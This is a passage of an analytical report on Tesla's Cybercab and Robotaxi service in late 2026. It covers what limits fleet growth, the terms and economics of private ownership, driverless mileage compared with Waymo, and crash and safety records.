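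Hours improved most clearly in Dallas, where Model Ys ran around the clock from 11 November with no safety monitor in the driver's seat. When the Cybercab launched in Austin, the service there closed from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., which left out people going home from bars and those who start work early.

The rules on who may ride did not change. As in Austin, anyone with the Robotaxi app could request a car in Dallas.

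Using highways could improve some trips more than adding cars would. If highway routes cut the average time a car spends on each ride from 30 minutes to 24, the same fleet could give 25 percent more rides. Tesla was driving Cybercabs on highways outside the taxi service, since Modern Robotics & A.I. published a photograph of one on Interstate 280 near Palo Alto, California, on 19 September. The car may have had temporary controls and a person supervising it, so the photograph doesn't show how close Tesla was to taking passengers on highways.

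### What limits the growth

Before a new Cybercab can pick anyone up, Tesla has to build it, get permission to run it, check the software on local streets, arrange somewhere to charge and clean it, and have staff ready to help when it gets stuck. A shortage at any of the later steps can leave finished cars idle.

**Factory output** was probably not the main limit this autumn. NHTSA estimated that about 1,000 Cybercabs already existed in early September, but Tesla did not have more than 1,000 on the Texas register until late November. Although some of the early cars were surely for testing and some had steering wheels, this still suggests that Tesla could build Cybercabs faster than it could use them. It registered an average of about 12 a day between the launch and the end of November, while its installed capacity works out at more than 340 a day. Production will matter more if Tesla opens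 many cities at once.

Permits explain where Tesla has expanded better than they explain how fast. Kothari noted that Texas and Florida have fewer regulatory obstacles than other states, which lets Tesla add cars and expand its service areas more quickly. But Tesla already had permission in Dallas when it launched the Cybercab in Austin, and it waited eleven more weeks before expanding there.

Checking a new city takes time even though Tesla uses the same software everywhere. Roughly, Tesla has to drive the streets with staff on board, find the places where the car hesitates or chooses badly, and then fix the software or route cars around those places. It usually starts with Model Ys and safety monitors and removes the monitors later. In Dallas, seven months passed between the first Model Y rides and the first Cybercab rides.

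Tesla has already done part of this work in Miami, where it runs Model Ys. The Cybercab uses the same software but has a different body, so staff still have to check details such as pickup spots and how to recover a stuck car with no steering wheel. Tesla had no taxi service in Las Vegas or Arizona by early December, so those launches will probably take longer than Miami's unless it skips the Model Y stage.

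**Charging and cleaning sites** also limit the size of the fleet. A robotaxi has no driver to wipe the seats, pick up a forgotten phone or plug in the car at an ordinary charger. If each car needs two hours a day in a bay, and Tesla does all the work while the service is closed for eight hours at night, one bay can handle four cars. A fleet of 300 would then need 75 bays, and a fleet of 1,107 would need 277.

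Running around the clock lets Tesla spread the work over the whole day and manage with as few as 25 bays for 300 cars, but one car in twelve is then always off the road. The bays also have to be close to the passengers, because a car that drives five miles to a cheap lot on the edge of town wastes time and battery on every round trip.

**Remote staff** could become the hardest limit if the cars keep getting stuck. At Waymo's February ratio of about one agent on duty for every 43 cars, 300 Cybercabs would need 7 agents on duty and 1,107 would need 26, which a company of Tesla's size could easily manage. Two million would need more than 46,000 on duty at once, and several times that many employees to cover every shift.

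Tesla may need more operators per car than Waymo, because driving a stuck car out of the way probably takes longer than responding to a query from its software. Tesla also has to plan for days when many cars get stuck at once. If a storm or a broken traffic signal stops 30 cars within a few minutes and each takes five minutes to free, seven operators would need more than 20 minutes to clear them all. To grow cheaply, Tesla has to make the cars need help less often, and hiring more operators only gives it time to do that.

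## Can private owners buy and run a Cybercab, and do the economics work?

Tesla can also put more Cybercabs on the road by selling them. A private owner buys, parks, charges and cleans the car, so Tesla needs less money and fewer depots. Tesla also seems to have spare cars. *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet* (Malik, 2026) reports that Tesla told the YouTube channel Munro Live it was building Cybercabs faster than its taxi service was adding them.

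By early December, a few people had been able to order a Cybercab for personal use, but nobody could earn money with it.

### What Tesla is selling

Tesla opened Cybercab orders on 13 November 2026, by invitation only. The car costs $29,990 before taxes, which makes it Tesla's cheapest ever, according to Levin's *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*. Buyers pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit for a December delivery window that Tesla doesn't guarantee. TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* reports that the company has not explained how it chooses buyers.

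Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, described the sales agreements, which Axios had obtained. With some details from TechSpot, the main terms are:

- The owner pays $299 a month for a subscription, with the first month included. It covers the self-driving software, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshields. Tesla can raise the price with 30 days' notice.
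- The owner has to buy insurance separately.
- The car drives only in areas that Tesla supports, and Tesla can change the boundaries.
- The owner can't use the car for ride-hailing or deliveries without Tesla's permission.
- The owner generally can't lend the car to anyone without riding along, though Tesla can allow exceptions through its app.
- The owner can't sell the car without Tesla's permission. The penalty is at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely.

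Tesla charges $99 a month for FSD on its other models. Those owners can cancel and drive the car themselves, but a Cybercab can't drive on public roads without a subscription.

Insurance may be hard to arrange. Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover a private car that drives itself, or how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash. Sharing liability with the owner would be odd, since the owner can prevent a crash only by not using the car.

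The service areas are another serious limit. Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* lists all eight Robotaxi cities in Texas and Florida as supported, with deliveries starting in Austin. Malik reported that Tesla would deliver only to the five Texas cities. Both could be right if Tesla supports driving in more cities than it delivers to. Musk has said the car will be available nationwide as regulators approve it.

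### Does it make sense for private use?

TechSpot put the cost of the car and subscription at about $47,600 over five years, before taxes, charging and insurance. That is more than a new Model 3 or Model Y, though the Cybercab's subscription includes maintenance. Musk called the monthly fee too high and said it should be about $115, which would cut the five-year total to roughly $36,800.

A private Cybercab works only where Tesla supports it, so the obvious alternative is to order a Robotaxi. If the car is worth nothing after five years, it costs its owner about $500 a month, or $800 with the subscription. That $800 would buy 40 rides a month at $20, the fare for the September trip to the Domain. Someone who takes fewer rides would probably save money by using the app, and wouldn't have to insure or clean a car. But an owner gets a car that is usually close by and that other passengers haven't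 used, which may be worth a lot to people who have waited half an hour for a Robotaxi.

Buyers also risk a recall if NHTSA rejects Tesla's certification of the car.

### The first deliveries and the Brownlee bet

In October 2024, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee promised to shave his head on camera if Tesla sold Cybercabs to regular customers for $30,000 before 2027. Musk accepted the bet in February 2026. Brownlee has since ordered a Cybercab and said he will "honor the spirit of the bet" if it ships in time, according to *Marques Brownlee shares an update on his Tesla Cybercab order* (Renesis, 2026).

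At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and linked the timing to the bet, saying "I do hate losing bets" (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*). He said this though the software an owner needs to rescue a stuck car was still unfinished.

This leaves Tesla very little time to test the software with ordinary owners before the end of the year. Musk said he wanted to be cautious about safety, and selling only a few cars limits the harm if something goes wrong. But we couldn't learn much from a few deliveries to chosen buyers about wider sales, which Musk expects sometime in 2027. Landymore recalled that in June 2025 a Model Y drove itself from the Texas factory to its buyer, one day before a deadline Musk had set. Tesla made no more such deliveries for at least eight months.

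### When could an owner earn money?

In 2019 Musk said that Tesla owners would be able to add their cars to a taxi network and make as much as $30,000 a year in gross profit from each one. When he presented the Cybercab in 2024, he again described owners earning money while they slept. Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, pointed out that customers paid up to $15,000 for FSD and that none of them can yet run their car as a robotaxi.

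Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has suggested that customers' cars could join the network in the second quarter of 2027, TechSpot reported. At the December meeting, Musk compared the future network to Uber and Airbnb but gave no start date. He told an investor who wanted to own a Cybercab that "the taxi life is a hard life", according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

### What a robotaxi earns and costs

A robotaxi earns money only when it carries a passenger. It also has to drive empty to pickups, chargers and cleaning sites, which wears out the car without earning a fare. The owner has to cover electricity, cleaning, insurance and depreciation (the value the car loses as it ages), and somebody has to pay the remote staff.

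Neither Tesla nor Waymo publishes enough figures to calculate the profit on one car. The example below assumes that Tesla lets a private owner put a Cybercab on its network. Only the car's price and the subscription are Tesla's real terms, and Tesla might charge commercial owners more. The last column shows how much yearly profit the owner would lose if the input in that row became 20 percent worse and the others stayed the same.

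| Input | Value | Basis | Amount per year | Profit lost if 20% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $1.50 per paid mile | Assumption | $45,000 income | $6,300 |
| Total distance | 50,000 miles a year | Assumption | Included in fares | $5,900 |
| Empty miles | 40% of the total | Assumption | Included in fares | $4,200 |
| Tesla's share | 30% of fares | Assumption, from the 25 to 30% Musk suggested in 2019 | $13,500 cost | $2,700 |
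| Depreciation | $29,990 over five years | Tesla's price; lifespan and zero resale value assumed | $5,998 cost | $1,200 |
| Insurance | $500 a month | Assumption | $6,000 cost | $1,200 |
| Cleaning and plugging in | $10 a day | Assumption | $3,650 cost | $730 |
| Subscription | $299 a month | Tesla's price for private owners | $3,588 cost | $718 |
| Electricity | 4 cents a mile | Assumption | $2,000 cost | $400 |

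The owner would make about $10,300 a year before tax, which is a very good return on a $30,000 car but only about a third of what Musk promised in 2019.

The example assumes that each car drives 137 miles a day, and Tesla's figures help more with this assumption than with any other. Tesla's driverless cars covered about 8 million miles between the end of September and early December, or around 120,000 a day. The company had 1,507 of them registered in Texas in mid-November, which works out to about 80 miles a day per car, or 160 if only half were in service.

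The owner's profit depends most on the fare. The owner breaks even at about $1 per paid mile, so a price war between Tesla, Waymo and Uber could easily wipe out the profit. Jefferies had already found Tesla cheaper than the other two. A high fare helps only if the trips are efficient. The long ride to the Domain, for example, earned only about $17 an hour.

Insurance is probably the most uncertain cost. If it were twice as expensive as assumed, the profit would fall to around $4,300. A bad crash record could raise insurance costs and drive away riders.

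The example does not list remote staff as a separate cost, on the assumption that Tesla pays them from its share of the fares. At Waymo's February ratio of one agent on duty for every 43 cars, and an assumed $30 an hour around the clock, they would cost about $6,100 per car per year, almost half of Tesla's $13,500. If the cars needed twice as many staff, the cost would use up nearly all of Tesla's share, and Tesla would have to take a larger share of the fares or charge owners a higher subscription.

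### How much does a cheap car help?

The best argument for the Cybercab is its low cost per mile. Most taxi rides carry only one or two people, so a small car can handle most of them with a smaller battery and less electricity than a large car. In the example, the owner's costs, excluding Tesla's share, come to about 42 cents per mile driven, or 71 cents per paid mile.

Musk said in October 2024 that operating costs would eventually fall to about 20 cents a mile. At Tesla's current terms for private owners, depreciation and the subscription alone come to 19 cents a mile. Tesla could get closer to 20 cents with its own fleet because it doesn't pay retail prices. A car that lasted 500,000 miles instead of 250,000 would halve the depreciation per mile.

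Waymo's cars have cost far more. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, told the German magazine *Manager Magazin* in 2021 that a Jaguar or Chrysler with all of Waymo's equipment cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class. A new S-Class started at about $110,000 in the United States. If a Waymo car cost $130,000 and also lasted five years, it would depreciate by $26,000 a year, about $20,000 more than the Cybercab. Waymo would need to charge roughly 67 cents more per paid mile to cover the difference.

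That is a large advantage for Tesla, but it may be shrinking. In 2024 Waymo announced a newer sensor system with 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five. It said the system would cost much less but gave no price. Waymo can also narrow the gap by keeping its cars busier or running them for longer.

The same arithmetic weakens Tesla's case for leaving out lidar. If lidar and radar added $5,000 to the price of a Cybercab, the owner would pay an extra $1,000 a year. The car would cover this by driving only 3 or 4 percent more miles with the same share of paying passengers, so even a small gain in reliability could pay for the sensors.

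### Should small investors buy fleets?

At the September launch, Tesla began handing out a form for businesses interested in buying a fleet of Cybercabs. The businesses would run the cars on Tesla's network and share the revenue, according to Tangermann's *There's a Huge Economic Problem With Tesla's Cybercabs* (2026).

Lambert objects that Tesla would keep the cars if they were really so profitable. In the example, the owner earns about $51,000 over five years after covering the full price of the car. Tesla could earn that money itself by keeping the car, and a company as valuable as Tesla shouldn't find it hard to pay for more $30,000 cars. According to Dow, Musk said on the October earnings call that most Cybercabs would stay with Tesla.

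The objection is a good warning, but it doesn't prove that the cars lose money. Hotel and restaurant chains often let other people own profitable branches so the chain can grow faster. Fleet owners could likewise find parking, clean the cars and handle local problems that Tesla doesn't want to manage in every city. Tesla would also get cash immediately from each sale.

Lambert also cited MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company that bought more than 4,000 Teslas, expecting them to hold their value and eventually earn money as robotaxis. Tesla then spent two years cutting new-car prices. Used Teslas lost value about three times as fast as the wider used-car market, and MisterGreen went bankrupt. The same could happen to Cybercab investors if Tesla made the car cheaper or replaced it with a better one.

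A larger problem is that an investor would have little control over the fare, the distance driven and the share of empty miles, the three inputs that matter most in the example. Tesla would have a lot of influence over all of them. It could lower fares to compete with Waymo, or add its own cars to the same streets and leave the investor's cars with fewer passengers. Tesla might still profit from the extra rides while the investor's cars lost money. Before buying a fleet, an investor would want Tesla to guarantee a minimum income or at least limit how many cars it adds nearby.

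## Has Tesla overtaken Waymo?

Nationwide, Waymo still drives roughly three times as many driverless miles a week as Tesla. In Austin, though, Tesla has probably been ahead since around the end of October, and it is growing much faster.

Musk declared victory a little too early. In late October, an X user named Jason Scharf posted a chart of driverless miles in Austin and wrote that "the battle for Autonomous Austin might already be over". Musk replied, "It was never a real contest."

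### The chart behind the claim

The chart came from Robotaxi Tracker, a community site. Its fleet counts rely partly on sightings, but it takes mileage from the companies' own reports. Tesla publishes its mileage weekly, while Waymo publishes quarterly, about three months after the quarter ends.

Tesla reported 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor in the week ending 18 October, up 30 percent from the week before. Musk compared this with 406,000 miles a week for Waymo. Lambert pointed out that the Waymo figure was an average for April to June, whereas Tesla's was for its best week ever.

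The timing matters because the margin was only 8 percent. A week earlier, Tesla had driven about 337,000 miles in Austin and would have lost the same comparison.

"Never" is also clearly wrong. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin without a human driver by the end of June, including about 5.3 million in the second quarter. Tesla's driverless cars had covered 3.1 million miles across all their cities by 18 October, according to Tesla's first safety report on the service.

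### A fairer comparison in Austin

Waymo's Austin mileage for the autumn isn't out yet, but there are two ways to estimate it. One is to assume it grew as fast as Waymo's mileage in California, where the state publishes newer data. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles there from July to September, 18 percent more than in the previous quarter. The same growth would put Austin at about 480,000 miles a week.

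The other way is to use fleet size. Waymo had more than 250 cars in Austin in May and more than 300 by 1 September, according to a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). That increase of about 20 percent gives almost the same answer.

Waymo was probably still slightly ahead in Austin in the week Musk was celebrating. But at the rate Tesla was growing, it would have passed 480,000 within a week or two.

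Tesla's lead in Austin is probably large by now. Its driverless cars were covering 230,400 miles a day nationwide by early December, up from 80,600 about six weeks earlier, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026), a Chinese post about Tesla's public mileage counter. The December rate equals about 1.6 million miles a week. In mid-October, 78 percent of Tesla's driverless miles were in Austin. Even if that share has since dropped to 50 percent, Tesla would still be driving about 800,000 miles a week in the city.

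### The national gap

When Musk made his claim, Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla nationwide. Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week from April to June, while Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week. Lambert noted that Waymo drove more in each of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its whole network.

The ratio of seven is now out of date. If Waymo's mileage everywhere grew as it did in California over the summer, it would be about 4.6 million miles a week, or 2.9 times Tesla's 1.6 million. Using Waymo's spring average instead gives a ratio of only 2.4, but that repeats Musk's mistake of comparing a new figure with an old one.

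The true figure for Waymo is probably a bit higher, because its published total leaves out Dallas, Houston, Miami and the other newer cities. The mileage it lists for Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta adds up to the whole 271.3 million. The omitted cities had at least 500 cars at the start of September, compared with roughly 3,100 in the five areas that Waymo counts. If they are included, about 5 million miles a week seems a reasonable estimate for Waymo, or three times Tesla's figure.

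Waymo's lead in total miles is much larger. Tesla passed 10 million miles on 2 December, while Waymo had already reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At its spring pace, Waymo would have added another 85 million since then, bringing its total to about 36 times Tesla's.

Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, wrote that it was unclear whether Tesla's total included miles with a safety monitor. It probably doesn't, because the 10 million looks like a continuation of the driverless count. The cars had to average about 153,000 miles a day to get from 3.1 million on 18 October to 10 million on 2 December, which is almost exactly halfway between the two daily rates on Tesla's counter.

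### How busy is each car?

Dividing daily mileage by the number of cars shows whether Waymo is ahead because it has more cars or because it drives each one more. Neither company publishes the number of cars in use each day, so the result depends on the assumed fleet size. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) put Waymo's fleet at 3,500 in June, and Kothari cited Robotaxi Tracker's count of more than 1,300 Teslas in December.

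| Company and period | Miles per day | Cars assumed | Miles per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, April to June | 557,000 | 3,500, its whole US fleet | 159 |
| Waymo in California, July to September | 362,000 | 2,100 in the Bay Area and Los Angeles | 172 |
| Tesla, early December | 230,400 | 1,300, from Robotaxi Tracker | 177 |
| Tesla, early December | 230,400 | 1,841, all its robotaxis registered in Texas | 125 |

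The first row is a little low because the 3,500 cars include some in cities whose miles Waymo leaves out. The last row is probably too low as well, since some registered cars were not yet in service.

Tesla's cars therefore seem to drive about as far each day as Waymo's, a big change from the spring, when Tesla had few cars and often none available. This means Waymo's lead in weekly miles now comes mostly from having more cars. At 177 miles a day, Tesla would need about 4,000 cars to drive 5 million miles a week.

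### What miles leave out

Robotaxis also drive without passengers. In California, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles from July to September were without a rider, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. Its mileage rose by 18 percent while the number of rides fell by 3 percent. Judged by mileage alone, the service would have appeared to be growing quickly.

Hubbard suggested several possible reasons, including a fleet that had grown faster than demand and cars being used to prepare for new areas. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months, resuming at the end of July. Rides recovered to a record 357,000 a week in September.

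The same thing could be happening at Tesla, which has been adding cars quickly. California makes Waymo report its empty miles, but Tesla doesn't have to file the same data because it has no driverless taxis there.

Detours also inflate mileage, so a company that keeps its cars off highways can look busier by this measure. The 70-minute ride to the Domain, for example, added far more miles to Tesla's total than the direct route would have.

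Paid rides would be a better measure of how many people each service helps. Waymo was giving more than 500,000 a week in June. Tesla's weekly report gives miles, so its rides can only be roughly estimated. If Tesla's cars carried passengers for the same share of their miles as Waymo's in California, and the average trip was the same length, 4.25 miles, Tesla would be giving about 200,000 rides a week. The real number could easily be half that if many of the cars are driving empty.

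### Cities, highways and prices

Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas and is preparing to enter about a dozen more, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). It also plans to launch in ten other countries, including Japan, Germany and England. At the start of September, its service areas in a dozen US cities covered nearly 1,500 square miles. In late October, it began adding nearly 250 more in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). That expansion was about the size of Tesla's entire Austin service area in March.

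Within Austin, Tesla covers more ground than Waymo.

| Measure | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| US cities with driverless rides | 8 | 15 |
| Service area in Austin | About 245 square miles in March, since extended to Round Rock and Cedar Park | About 150 square miles in September |
| Highways | Not in Austin as of mid-September | In use in California |
| Airports | No comparable data | Testing at Dallas Love Field in August |
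| Hours | Around the clock in Dallas since November | Around the clock |

Waymo doesn't offer highway routes in every city. In August, it said it would soon begin driverless tests on Dallas freeways, the last step before taking passengers on them.

The best comparison of price and waiting time is still the one by Jefferies, which found that Tesla was cheaper but had longer waits. It predates the Cybercab, so Tesla's waits may have become shorter since.

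### Growth against size

Tesla's daily mileage nearly tripled in about six weeks, or roughly 18 percent growth a week. The increase was also large in absolute terms, whereas companies that start from almost nothing often grow fast only in percentage terms. Tesla added about a million miles a week in that time, while Waymo's summer growth in California added less than 400,000.

Tesla also reached 10 million miles in less time than Waymo. Kothari noted that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million. Waymo had a safety driver aboard for most of those early miles, which makes Tesla's pace look even better. But Waymo was inventing much of the technology at the time, while Tesla started its taxi service with far better computers and years of data from customers' cars.

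Waymo is also expanding, from roughly 4,000 cars to a planned 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report summarized by Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It recently borrowed $5 billion to pay for expansion.

The table shows how long Tesla would need to match Waymo's weekly mileage if Tesla starts at 1.6 million miles a week and Waymo at 5 million. In the last column, Waymo's mileage grows at the pace its fleet plan implies, which is fivefold in 14 months, or about 2.7 percent a week.

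| Tesla's growth per week | Waymo stays the same | Waymo grows as planned |
|---|---|---|
| 18%, its recent pace | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 9%, half that | 13 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 3% | 38 weeks | About 7 years |

Tesla would catch up with Waymo in January 2027 or some time in the 2030s, depending on the assumptions, so no single row deserves much weight.

The outcome in the first row is the least likely. If each car drove as far as it does now, Tesla would have to add about 2,700 cars in seven weeks, or 55 a day. In November it registered about 18 Cybercabs a day in Texas. Even if the factory could build cars that fast, Tesla would need enough riders for them.

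Part of the recent growth also came from longer operating hours, according to 常岩CY. A service that goes from 16 hours a day to 24 can drive up to 50 percent more with the same cars, but after that it can grow only by adding cars or using them more efficiently.

Both companies have also seen declines. Tesla's paid miles, most of them driven with a monitor aboard, fell 36 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Tesla’s Robotaxi Numbers Are Heading the Wrong Way*. But Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported in July that Tesla's driverless miles had grown by more than 10 percent a week for months, so the service was becoming more driverless as it shrank. Waymo's freeway pause also reduced its ridership, and its California rides in July and August were about 9 percent below June's.

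A serious crash or an unfavorable decision from NHTSA could slow Tesla far more than that. Waymo's plan could also slip, since it reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of December, nearly twice as many as it had in October. If it falls far short and Tesla keeps up even half its recent pace, Tesla could be driving more miles than Waymo by the spring.

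## How safe have Tesla's driverless cars been?

Tesla's driverless cars have had many minor collisions but very few injuries, probably fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They haven't driven nearly far enough for anyone to know whether they are less likely than human drivers to kill people.

### Where the numbers come from

Tesla publishes a weekly safety report on its driverless Robotaxis. The first came out on 22 October 2026 and covered 3.1 million miles up to 18 October. The Chinese news site DoNews summarized the results in a short machine-written brief. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance.

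Those headline counts leave out minor collisions, such as a Robotaxi scraping a dumpster. They also leave out cars that stop in traffic or break traffic laws without hitting anything.

Federal data provide a partial check. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes if the self-driving system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. But NHTSA doesn't make them report how far their cars drive, as Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained in a June letter published by Markey's office (2026). Outsiders therefore have to combine the federal crash reports with Tesla's own mileage figures to calculate a crash rate. The order also doesn't cover incidents without a crash, such as a stalled robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

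Each crash report includes a short narrative of what happened. Until May 2026, Tesla redacted the whole narrative in every Robotaxi crash report as confidential business information. No other operator of self-driving cars did this, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla then refiled all 17 of its reports with the full narratives, and it left the narratives in at least some later reports unredacted.

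Tesla has continued to redact reports about customers' cars. One concerns a Tesla that crossed a highway median in New Jersey with driver assistance on and killed a man, which Lambert (2026) reported in October in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. The counts below exclude this crash because the car was not a Robotaxi.

### How many crashes?

The latest full tally, covering July 2025 to September 2026, is from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by Brad Munchen, a critic of Tesla. The Cybercab figures are from *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

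| Operation | Reported crashes | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis with a safety monitor | 19 | 2 |
| Driverless Robotaxis, both models | 24 | 1 |
| Driverless Cybercabs, probably part of the 24 | 4 | Accounts conflict |
| Cybercabs with a human at the controls | 4 | Accounts conflict |

If the 24 driverless crashes include the four Cybercabs, the other 20 involved Model Ys.

Tesla's driverless cars had more crashes in August and September than in earlier months, but they also drove much more. Motorhead argues that Tesla's safety is getting worse, because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that the cars had driven 380,000 miles by late July and 1 million by 3 September. By the end of September, they had driven nearly 2 million.

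If Tesla's driverless cars drove about 450,000 miles in August, they crashed roughly once every 50,000 miles that month. In September, they crashed closer to once every 160,000 miles. The numbers are small, and later filings could add to the September count, but so far the crash rate appears to have fallen after August.

### What happened in the crashes

The 17 crash narratives Tesla released in May all involve Model Ys in Austin with a monitor aboard. In seven, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward. In one more, a car reversed into it, and in another, a dog ran into it. In six, the Tesla hit something stationary while its software was driving, including a metal chain, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole. Remote operators caused the last two crashes.

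EVwire described two driverless crashes from the filing for mid-June to mid-July, one in Austin and one in Dallas. In both, a human driver caused the collision while the Model Y was stationary and empty.

**Remote operators** had caused five crashes by the end of September, all at low speed:

- In July 2025 an operator drove a Model Y over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury.
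- In January 2026 an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May a car hit a tree stump in Houston. Electrek (2026) reported that this was the first crash Tesla had formally labeled as remotely driven.
- In August a car in Dallas got stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and an operator brushed the SUV at 0.4 mph.
- The same month, an operator hit a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mph.

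*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) stressed that every remote takeover in the crash data ended in a collision. This is true but tells us very little without the number of takeovers that ended safely, which crash reports don't include. Motorhead found no remotely driven crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but Waymo's remote staff don't drive the cars.

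**The bollard collision** in August got more attention than any of these. A driverless Model Y with a passenger aboard tried to turn right at a large Austin intersection, where plastic bollards closed off the inside corner to protect pedestrians. In the passenger's video, the car creeps forward, backs up, creeps forward again and drives through the bollards with a thud, according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*.

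Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) reported that Reddit users identified the intersection and found the posts already in place in Google Street View images from February 2024. The car's hesitation suggests that it had noticed something in the way, so the fault may have been in its planning rather than its cameras. The posts were flexible enough for the car to continue its trip, but they mark a space where pedestrians expect to be safe from cars.

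The Cybercab crashes since September were mostly minor. The driverless ones all happened in Austin at about 5 mph or less, according to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno. Loynds lists a pothole, a parking-lot collision, a rear-end collision and a car that crossed a sidewalk at 3 mph and drove off the curb. The last is the most worrying, despite the low speed.

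Cybercabs with a human at the controls had some faster crashes. One hit an SUV at 11 mph in Lehi, Utah. Another Cybercab and a passenger car collided at 53 mph, and Tesla listed the injuries as unknown. In October, photographs showed a Cybercab in Philadelphia with its driver-side door panel torn off. Lambert (2026) noted in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that nobody knew who was at fault and that Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis there.

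### Did anyone get hurt in a driverless Tesla?

Probably at least one person was injured in a crash with a driverless Tesla, although Tesla reported no such injuries. Motorhead found one driverless crash in August or September with an injury that required hospitalization. Loynds describes a 5 mph Cybercab crash in Austin that led to a minor injury and a hospital visit. Webtekno, however, reports that both Cybercab injury crashes happened during faster test drives with a human driver.

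These accounts may describe different crashes, and the driverless crash may have involved a Model Y. Tesla may also define an injury differently in its own report. The "hospitalization" category doesn't necessarily mean a serious injury. Tesla used it in July 2025 for a safety monitor who reported pain and sought a medical evaluation after an SUV hit the car from behind at low speed.

No death involving a driverless Robotaxi had come to light by early December.

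### What makes a comparison fair?

Tesla's driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or one every 83,000 miles. Electrek earlier put the figure for human drivers at one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. By those figures, Tesla's cars crash six times as often, but the comparison has several problems.

The national figure seems to count each crash once, even though most crashes involve at least two vehicles. Tesla's count includes every crash its cars are in, so the figure for human drivers should be how often an average car is in a crash, which is roughly once every 300,000 miles for police-reported crashes. In its safety report on FSD in customers' cars, Tesla correctly counts the vehicles involved.

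Drivers also don't report many crashes to police. NHTSA has estimated that about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone go unreported. Electrek corrected for unreported crashes and estimated that humans crash once every 200,000 miles. Applying the same correction to the 300,000-mile figure gives one crash every 120,000 miles, which makes Tesla's rate only about 1.4 times the human rate.

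Even that may be too harsh on Tesla. Few people would count touching an SUV at 0.4 mph as a crash. Tesla's taxis also avoided highways in Austin, and city streets have more crashes per mile. Compared with human drivers on the same streets and for the same kind of collision, Tesla's rate of minor crashes could turn out to be no worse.

Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are better for comparison because they are harder to overlook or exclude by definition. Tesla's robotaxi report uses both measures. Its nine expected injury crashes in 3.1 million miles work out to one every 345,000 miles. That is almost as often as an average American car is in a police-reported crash of any kind, so Tesla presumably used a benchmark for busy city streets. If Tesla didn't correct for unreported injuries, the expected number should be about 13, which would make Tesla's record look better.

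Tesla's taxis ran from 6 a.m. to midnight in October, according to DoNews, so they missed the early hours of the morning, when drunk drivers are more common. If Tesla's benchmark includes those hours, it overstates how many crashes human drivers would have during the taxis' operating hours.

### Waymo's results

Waymo has published a much more detailed comparison. Its latest full analysis covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counted crashes regardless of who caused them. Its cars were in 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers were, 82 percent fewer with any injury and 82 percent fewer with an airbag deployment.

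By September the figure for serious crashes had reached 95 percent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The breakdown on Waymo's safety page matches this:

| Crash outcome | All areas | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer | 84% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer | 100% fewer |

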